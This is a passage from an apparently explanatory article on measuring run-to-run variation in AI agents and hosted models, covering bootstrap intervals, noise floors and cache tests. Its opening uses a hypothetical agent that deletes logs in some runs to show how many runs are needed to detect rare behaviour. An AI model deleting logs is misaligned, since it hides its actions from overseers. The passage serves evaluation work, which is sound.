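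Detecting a rare behaviour takes many runs of the same task. If an agent deletes the logs in 6% of runs, there is a 54% chance that none of ten runs will show it. A 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion requires 49 runs, or 299 if the agent deletes the logs in only 1% of runs.

The bootstrap is a simple way to calculate a confidence interval for any of these measures. Software randomly draws a new set of tasks from the original, allowing repeats and keeping the set the same size, then recalculates the measure. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. All the runs of a task have to stay together, because ten runs of each of 100 tasks aren't 1,000 independent observations. Lyu and colleagues resampled both the tasks and the prompt variants, since both could have been chosen differently.

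Similar tasks should also be resampled together. The 50 clinical tasks belong to only five families, and when the researchers resampled whole families, the interval for how often Llama's orders differed at a temperature of 0.05 ran from 0% to 100%. The study shows that such differences happen, but not how common they are elsewhere.

### Measuring a hosted service

A user of a hosted model can't see or set the serving state, but can send the same task repeatedly and compare the actions, interpretations and outcomes. If the service allows greedy decoding and the tools run in a fixed environment on the user's own machine, any variation must come from the service. The cause could be batch size, different GPUs, or a provider using more than one quantised version, and the user can't tell which from the outputs alone.

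Some services don't allow greedy decoding or a fixed seed, and Morla and colleagues had neither for their three hosted models. Their noise floor was still valid because they measured it from repeated calls, which include any variation the service introduces. But it couldn't separate sampling noise from numerical noise.

If a user tests one prompt in the morning and another in the evening, a difference in the results could come from the server's load. Alternating between the prompts spreads changes in load evenly over both. Repeating the same requests over several days can also reveal a change in the service. If runs a minute apart disagree 10% of the time and runs a week apart disagree 30% of the time, the provider has probably changed the model, its settings or the software.

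Users can partly test whether prefix reuse changes a model's answers. The user puts a new random identifier at the start of a prompt and sends the prompt three times in a row. The server has to compute the first request from scratch, but may reuse cached results for the other two. If, over many identifiers, the first answer differs from the second more often than the second differs from the third, prefix reuse is a likely cause. Some services report how many tokens came from the cache, so the user can check that only the second and third requests reused the prompt.

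Token measures are more limited because calculating a flip rate requires the model's probabilities for a text that the user supplies, which many services don't return. If a service gives log-probabilities for its own output, the user can still check the margin at the divergence point. A near-tie there is consistent with numerical noise, while a large margin suggests a different model version or a fault.

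If a model's weights are public, the user can also run them on a private server and compare the results with the hosted service's. The private runs show how much the original model varies under known conditions. If the hosted service's average success rate is clearly lower, its version of the model or its software probably differs, though quantisation may not be the cause.
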